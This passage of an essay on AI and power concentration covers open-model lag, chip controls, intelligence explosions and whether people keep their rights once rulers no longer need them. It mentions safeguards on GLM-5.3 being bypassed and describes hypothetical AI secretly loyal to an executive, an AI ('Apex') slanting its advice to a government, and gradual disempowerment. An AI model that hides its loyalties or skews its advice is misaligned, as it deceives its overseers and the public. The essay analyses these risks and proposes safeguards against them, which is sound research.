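Open models were further behind in cybersecurity. Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly smaller lag in July (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* concluded in December 2026 that the gap had "broadly held". The research group Epoch AI gives earlier figures for general ability in *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

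| Ability | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

These groups used different tests, so small differences between the rows mean little. The choice of test can greatly change the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

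Even so, the leaders do not seem to have been pulling away from open models. At a steady rate of progress, a constant lag means a constant ratio between leader and follower, as in the middle column of the growth table. But if progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger ratio. A three-month lead is an advantage of about 19% if the technology doubles every year, and a factor of eight if it doubles every month.

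The true gap is larger than these figures, because they cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, an open model that trails the public version by three months trails the company by seven.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use from April 2026, shows how long such an advantage can last. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI's and Barry's measurements also show a lag of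 several months.

Closed models may have an advantage that grows with their number of users. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies could gain a lead by training directly on feedback from their users. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. Someone who publishes a model's weights may never learn how people use it.

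### Training on a rival's answers

Developers who are behind can try to catch up through distillation, in which they send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model on the answers. Any company that sells access to its model gives competitors a chance to do this.

Followers can copy a leader's methods as well as its models' answers, so it is hard to tell how much distillation helps them. Forethought notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by copying American companies' training techniques and improving on them.

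Leading companies could widen their lead by guarding their models' answers more closely if followers depend mainly on distillation, but if distillation is a minor factor, this would achieve little and inconvenience honest customers. Either way, distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

### Chips and who has them

A leader can also hold followers back by limiting their computing power. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and Forethought thinks the US and its allies might extend these controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

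A chip shortage could make Chinese developers release new models less often, and open models would then fall further behind the leaders between releases. Suppose Moonshot's models are always two months behind the leaders when they come out, and nobody else releases a better open model in between. Open models would be five months behind on average if Moonshot released a model every six months, and eight months behind if it released one a year.

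Chip controls could therefore set back individuals everywhere as well as the countries they target, such as China. The best open models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers could also leave individuals further behind the leading American companies. Amazon and other American developers could supply some open models instead, but by Raschka's measure, Ergo was about three months behind Kimi.

Chips are already distributed very unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. With more than half of the total, the United States could do more AI work than the rest of the world combined, even if everyone's AI were equally good.

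These figures show where the chips are, and some of their owners are based elsewhere. Several rival American companies hold the chips in the United States, so none of them has close to 72%. But the government can give orders to all of them, and it has already made Anthropic restrict access to Fable and Mythos.

### Training on scattered computers

People who own a few chips each could try to pool them to train one model. Training on many chips usually means giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and part of the data. The copies learn separately, then combine what they have learned. They normally have to combine it so often that the chips need very fast connections, which is one reason companies build enormous data centres.

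*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used them to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. In one case, the copies of the model synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models performed worse than others of their size, though their makers were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

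The number of volunteers could be large. Folding@Home, a project that used people's home computers for biological research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Training a large AI model is very different work, so the project is better evidence of how large such cooperation could be than of how good the resulting model would be.

Kryś and colleagues think a collectively owned model could check concentrated power, but they expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement in distributed training and have far more chips. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several of their own data centres. Pooling chips is therefore more likely to keep the public close behind the leaders than to put it ahead. It also makes misuse harder to stop, because there is no obvious way to shut down a network without a central operator.

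### AI that improves itself

All these measurements come from a time when people still did much of the work of improving AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the total mental work done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

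A software intelligence explosion would give rivals less warning than any other kind. AI would improve the software that makes AI, and the better AI would improve it again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that, with the number of chips fixed, this can sustain itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the software.

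*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If research effort rises in step with software quality, then at 1.2 each doubling of quality takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and progress soon stalls. The evidence is therefore consistent with either an intelligence explosion or a stall.

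Davidson and colleagues add two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more chip factories. The table gives their estimates of the chance that progress keeps accelerating. Each row includes the loops above it.

| Newly automated work | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Who would probably gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
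| Designing chips | Many months to produce enough new chips | 75% | Also chip-industry companies in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Making chips | Years to build new factories | 90% | A much broader industrial base, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

The fastest route would concentrate power the most but is the least likely to work. The estimates leave out regulation and war, either of which could slow every route.

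Bottlenecks are the main objection to a sudden explosion. More thinking speeds up mathematics and programming a great deal, but it does less for drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive. AI research also needs experiments, which use chips that software cannot copy. 80,000 Hours accepts that the loop would eventually hit these limits.

When that happened, followers could reach the same limit a little later, and a lead based on software alone would shrink. The leader would have to use the interval to gain something harder to copy, such as factories, territory or weapons. The interval might be long, because Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effect of existing computing power by about ten trillion before reaching physical limits.

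### Industry that builds itself

Factories would take longer to speed up than AI software would. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so every year or less. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to make millions of robots.

Some jobs might be hard to automate and slow down everything else. Binder replies that workers who lose other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects people to have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then. This is a good answer if most workers can learn the remaining tasks, but a weaker one if only a few specialists can do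 them.

The leader in software might not lead in industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial race. China already has a strong industrial base, and a government that can override local objections may build factories sooner. Similarly, Binder points out that a country that forbids the robots may lose the lead to one that allows them.

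### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The Forethought essay asks whether one country could leave all the others behind without attacking anyone. It assumes that full automation makes a country's growth rate rise in proportion to its output, so that output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Size is a much greater advantage here than in Buterin's example. A country that starts twice as large as its rival is three times as large halfway to the date when the equation makes the larger country's output infinite, and 51 times as large after 98% of that time. Real growth would hit physical limits before that date, but the leader might already dominate when it does.

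Forethought considers four objections:

- Trade: a country with 25% of the world economy cannot outgrow the other 75% if they trade with one another, so the leader or its bloc needs more than half. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies already have more than half together.
- Dependence: no country can make advanced chips alone. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third for a time, but a fast-growing leader could recover quickly or separate gradually.
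- Diffusion: other countries can copy what the leader discovers. Forethought finds this objection the most convincing.
- Precedent: if 51 of 100 equal holders leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might stop the first split, unless a shared ideology or a binding promise held the winners together.

Diffusion is a strong objection because AI needs factories, materials and, at first, human hands, and most of these are outside the United States. Competing American companies would want to sell AI to a German manufacturer, whose robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

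A single company would have a harder task. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would turn the $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its equipment doubled monthly, the company could overtake everyone in nine months. At Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, it would need about nine years, and rivals would probably have caught up in AI long before then. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later considered it more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first.

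### Claiming what nobody owns yet

A country that outgrew the rest might still lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology, because the others would keep growing until they reached the same limits. It could prevent this by taking resources the others would need. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone confined to the planet.

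Forethought thinks a country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others realised what was at stake and acted in time. But a country that had already reached 90% could keep that share permanently by claiming 90% of the new resources. Gubrud wanted countries to agree on how to divide up space as a first step towards his security regime. They would have to do so while several of them could still enforce the agreement.

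## Whether people keep their rights when rulers no longer need them

Rulers have usually had practical reasons to treat their people tolerably, because they needed them to produce goods, pay taxes and defend the state. People could demand rights in return. Self-reproducing technology would supply the goods, revenue and weapons with little or no human labour, so rulers might take back any rights they had granted only because they had to. This worry applies to a public authority as well as to a dictator, since either could do without its citizens' taxes once it owned factories that build factories.

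### Drexler's two kinds of state

Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that most people function as "workers, larval workers, or worker-rearers". He warned that a state with replicating assemblers and advanced AI would need none of them. It would not have to control people to stay rich and strong, because it could "simply discard" them.

Drexler thought that what happens when a state no longer needs people would depend on whether it serves them or uses them. A democracy would mainly stop needing taxpayers and bureaucrats, and its citizens might be glad of that. He considered a state that uses people far more dangerous. Such states have always relied on human labour for their power, and mass murder has been expensive and difficult to organise, yet totalitarian states still killed millions of their own people. Drexler feared that they would kill many more once they no longer needed workers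 and killing became easy.

Most real states are a mixture of the two. Officials in a democracy serve the public partly because they think they should, and partly because the public can vote them out, go on strike or refuse to pay taxes. Nobody can tell how much of the officials' good behaviour depends on these powers while the public still has them. But rulers' need for their people has varied over time, and history gives some idea of what happened to rights when it changed.

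### Cheap weapons and costly ones

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell proposed as a general rule that expensive or complicated weapons lead to despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", and he thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible. Only three or four countries could afford to build atomic bombs, so he expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them and rule people who could not revolt.

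Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a much older case in their 2025 essay series *Intelligence Curse*. Bronze weapons were scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have them, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

Orwell's rule is that expensive weapons favour despots and cheap ones favour ordinary people. The first self-reproducing weapon would be very expensive and its copies nearly free, so by this rule it would favour a despot who kept it to himself, but ordinary people if they could get a copy. However, the rule has held up poorly since 1945. Dozens of colonies became independent within a generation, and democracy spread quickly from the 1970s to the 1990s, when the leading weapons were more expensive than ever. The price of a weapon may matter less than how many people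 it takes to use it.

### Mass armies and the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of their people serve in the military. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage later collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies possible by letting states move and supply huge numbers of men, and that precision weapons later made such armies less useful.

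Britain is the usual example of soldiers winning the vote. About 40% of its men could not vote before the First World War. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men aged 19 or older who had served in the war, and to many women over 30.

Mass armies also changed who paid for the state. Scheve and Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries over nearly two centuries. Countries that raised mass armies for major wars sharply increased their top tax rates. Giving more people the vote had little effect. Conscripts' families could argue that if the poor were risking their lives, the rich should give up some of their money.

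However, military service has often failed to bring rights. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but gave richer taxpayers more voting power until 1918. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history while denying its people basic political rights. New Zealand, by contrast, gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody expected them to fight.

The period after conscription ended is more relevant to automation. Britain released its last conscripts in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. But people lost some of the economic gains that had come with mass war. The top rate of American income tax, which reached 94% during the Second World War, is now 37%. However, both governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers.

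### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed a more general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, this coalition might be a few hundred officers and officials, while in a democracy it is a large share of the voters.

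Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend each year. He can divide it among his coalition or provide clean water worth $200 a year to each person in the country.

| Size of the winning coalition | Cash for each member | Water for each member | What the coalition prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $200 | Cash |
| 1 million | $1,000 | $200 | Cash |
| 10 million | $100 | $200 | Water |

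The ruler should switch to clean water once he needs more than five million supporters. Everyone outside the coalition then gets clean water too, even though he doesn't need their support. If machines replaced his soldiers, police and tax collectors, he might need only the few people who direct the machines. The theory predicts that he would then go back to paying his friends.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with larger coalitions provided more public goods and respected civil liberties more. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in 2008 that the statistical method did not properly control for democracy, and that many of the results weakened when they corrected it. The effect of a large coalition is therefore hard to separate from the effect of elections. Automation might separate them for the first time by leaving elections in place while reducing the number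 of people whose cooperation the government needs.

### The threat of revolt

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ruling elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Suppose an elite owns wealth worth 100, and a revolt would have a 30% chance of taking all of it. The elite should be willing to give up to 30 to prevent the revolt. But people can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps one year in ten. If the elite pays 30 in the dangerous year and nothing in the others, the people get an average of only 3 a year. They know this, so they won't settle for a promise to keep paying. The elite gives them the vote because it is harder to take back and lets them keep demanding a share after the danger has passed.

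Some evidence supports this account. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in other countries. Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies near the farm riots of 1830–31 elected more supporters of the 1832 Reform Act. Other economists think elites sometimes extended the vote for their own reasons. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the British elite wanted politicians to spend money on sanitation and other public works, and expected a larger electorate to make them do it.

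If automated police cut the chance of a successful revolt from 30% to 1%, the elite in the example would give up no more than 1. Peaceful protest might also lose its force, because a crowd cannot persuade a machine that obeys only the ruler to change sides. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, mostly against governments or occupiers, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One of their explanations is that large peaceful crowds persuade soldiers and officials to change sides.

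This theory also explains why people whose labour is needed gain rights from it only when they can refuse to work, move away or fight back. Slave owners and the lords of serfs needed labour badly, and took it by force. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, surviving peasants in much of western Europe used the shortage of workers to win better terms, but lords in parts of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Automation would remove a ruler's reason to enslave people as well as one of his reasons to listen to them.

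### What oil has done to democracy

Oil-producing countries are the closest existing test, because a small workforce can produce most of a government's income. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. Political scientists call this pattern a form of the "resource curse".

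Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

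*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so rulers gained little from it. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. One estimate put the governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

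Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often as those producing at least $500. Most of the oil states that Haber and Menaldo studied became somewhat more democratic, but Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

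The estimated size of oil's effect on democracy depends on the method. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, raising oil income by about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. The drop was 4.7 points when they assumed that the oil industry's effect changed in 1984 instead of 1980. Oil explained only about 3% of the variation in the scores of oil producers after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because the models include democracies. Earlier studies had found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies.

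Later work mostly supports a moderate version of the curse. Lall, using a statistical method that fills gaps in the data, also found a negative effect on democracy only after governments took control of the oil. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a clear negative link that varied a good deal by region and by a country's institutions. Some long-run statistical studies still find no reliable effect. Researchers also define the curse differently. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that some use the term to mean that oil makes countries less democratic, others to mean that it keeps existing dictatorships in power, and others to refer to political stability in general.

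Some evidence suggests that the effect can reverse. In 36 countries whose oil production had peaked, the average democracy score 15 years after the peak was about nine percentage points above its previous trend.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them.

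*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with Congo, its example of a country with great mineral wealth and very poor people. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but a comparison of many countries also suggests that institutions matter, because oil seems to do much more to keep dictators in power than to bring down democracies.

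Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil can also treat people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there remained extremely poor while the president's circle took the money.

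Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's ruler spent money on the population because he faced a serious threat of revolt and wanted to keep people from joining the rebels. The Omanis got schools and hospitals but not the power to remove their ruler. If Eibl and Hertog are right, a ruler with an automated army would not have needed to provide even the schools and hospitals.

Self-reproducing technology would make rulers more independent than oil does. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and foreign customers to buy the oil. Many of them also want their people to learn other work before the oil runs out. A government with automated factories, offices and armies would have fewer of these reasons to invest in people.

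### A sudden seizure of power

The most direct AI version of the danger is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use it to seize a state, including an established democracy. They think the likeliest people to try are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers. They identify three things that would increase the risk:

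- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Coups and dictatorships have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse, and this would remove them.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive might have AI systems trained to serve him while appearing to serve the law. Those systems could pass the same loyalty on to the next generation, which the armed forces might then buy.
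- **Exclusive access.** A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and get better advice, weapons and propaganda than anyone trying to stop them.

People have stopped coups by refusing to take part. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power. Officers would not storm the Russian parliament building, though machines that obeyed one leader would have done so, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

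Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups. They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent bodies and let outsiders test for secret loyalties. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to take over. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hope that some would be difficult for a leader to remove alone. Like divided control, their proposal works only while the institutions remain rivals.

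### A slow loss of influence

Drago and Laine describe a slower process that needs no conspiracy. Governments and companies invest in people because educated, healthy workers bring in taxes and profits. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, schools and hospitals stop paying for themselves. Governments come to depend on AI companies for taxes, and listen to them. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that elections might continue but lose much of their influence, because technology would be changing too fast for voters to steer it with an election every few years.

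In a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over that work, people lose influence over all three, and losses in one make it harder to resist losses in the others. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose customers to one that did not, so even those who saw the danger would feel pressure to hand decisions to AI. Everyone, including presidents and chief executives, might eventually lose control even if no AI system tried to take it.

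*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the last step. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the people at the top of governments and AI companies would lose power, though ordinary citizens would lose power to them. This seems right as long as those leaders understand what their AI systems are doing. A president who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day without being able to check them may have lost much of his control, even though he is still in office.

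| | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly very fast | Years or decades | Years or decades |
| Who loses power | Everyone outside a small group | People whose work AI can do | Possibly everyone |
| Needs somebody to plan it | Yes | No | No |
| Main remedy | Rules, audits and shared access | Spread AI and strengthen democracy | Track human influence and protect it |

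*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the slow accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might struggle to keep building chip factories and power stations, and a slowdown would give people time to react. The commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different problem, that the story seems to assume AI will stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

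The two speeds can also combine. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex whose AI runs security for a government council and advises it. Over several years, Apex's systems slightly slant the advice in the company's favour. Eventually its executives could take over openly, but they don't need to. Every decision already goes their way, and a public watching only for a military coup would not have noticed.

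### People whose work nobody needs today

The best evidence that rights can survive without economic usefulness is that many people without jobs already have them. About half of Americans are working at any one time, and the rest include children, pensioners, people caring for relatives and people too ill to work. Wealthy democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for people who will never work again.

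But these people are connected to people the state needs. Children will become workers, and they have parents who vote. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker expects to become one. Severely disabled people have relatives and friends who would be outraged if the state abandoned them. The evidence therefore shows that a society made up mostly of useful people can protect members who are not useful, but not what would happen if almost nobody were useful.

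Nazi Germany shows how much those connections can matter under a government that thinks people exist to serve the state. Its propaganda described disabled people as a burden on workers, and between January 1940 and August 1941 officials gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. Relatives and clergy protested, most famously the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, and Hitler ordered the gassings to stop because he was fighting a major war and needed public support. The protests only partly succeeded, since staff went on killing patients less visibly, by starvation and lethal drugs.

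Institutions can also outlive the conditions that produced them. People kept the vote after conscription ended, and monarchies survive in countries where kings lost their power long ago. People come to believe in their rights, courts enforce those rights, and politicians raised to respect them may never think of taking them away.

Most Black voters in the American South lost the vote in practice while the constitutional amendment protecting it was still in force. Black men had won the vote after the Civil War, in which nearly 200,000 of them fought for the Union. The national government withdrew its last troops from Southern politics in 1877, and over the following decades Southern states used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black people from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still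 depended on Black workers, which suggests that people who are needed but can't refuse to work have little protection.

Rights therefore seem likely to last for a time after rulers stop needing people, especially in countries where those rights are old and popular. No one knows how long they would last, because no government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people's work, taxes and military service at once. Such a government might also have centuries in which to take those rights away.

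### Owning the machines

People might regain some leverage if they owned the technology. Drago and Laine want to spread AI tools that make workers more productive, much as personal computers let small firms compete with large ones. This would help as long as people added something to the AI's work. If a person with an AI assistant produced 10% more than the AI could alone, an employer could pay for that 10%. Once the AI did as well alone, the tool would no longer protect wages.

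Someone who owned a productive machine could still live on what it made. But ownership depends on courts and police, and a ruler with far more machines could confiscate it. Owners would have leverage only if they could defend their machines, hide them or cut off something the ruler needed. It is fairly easy to hide a home computer running open weights, but hard to hide a household factory.

Drago and Laine also adopt Buterin's approach of building defences, because they expect a catastrophe to bring demands for central control. Their third remedy is to make institutions more democratic, but they think this would not last unless people kept some economic importance.

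### A public share and a vote

A government could instead own the technology on everyone's behalf and pay each citizen a share. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund divided 3% of its value equally among Norwegians each year, each person would receive about $9,000. Factories that build factories could support much larger payments.

Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016, after falling oil prices left the state short of money, the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 per person to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. They could still vote against the politicians responsible, and the size of the dividend became one of the main issues in state politics. A share is therefore only as secure as the recipients' power to punish whoever cuts it. A ruler could also threaten to stop payments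 to critics who had no other income.

Elections give people the legal power to remove a ruler, but somebody has to make the loser leave office. Today that depends on thousands of officials, judges, soldiers and police officers who would refuse to serve a president who had lost. If AI systems did their jobs, it would depend on those systems obeying the law. Legislators could require military AI to reject orders from anyone who had lost office, and have rival parties inspect it. They could also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most, even if machines would be cheaper.

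Each remedy covers a weakness in another. Privately owned machines would give people an income if the government stopped their payments, and payments would support people who had lost or sold their machines. Votes would let people defend both, as long as the state's forces obeyed the result.

People could negotiate such an arrangement most easily while governments still need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Davidson and colleagues think even powerful people have a reason to agree early, because none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. That reason weakens as one of them becomes more powerful than the rest.
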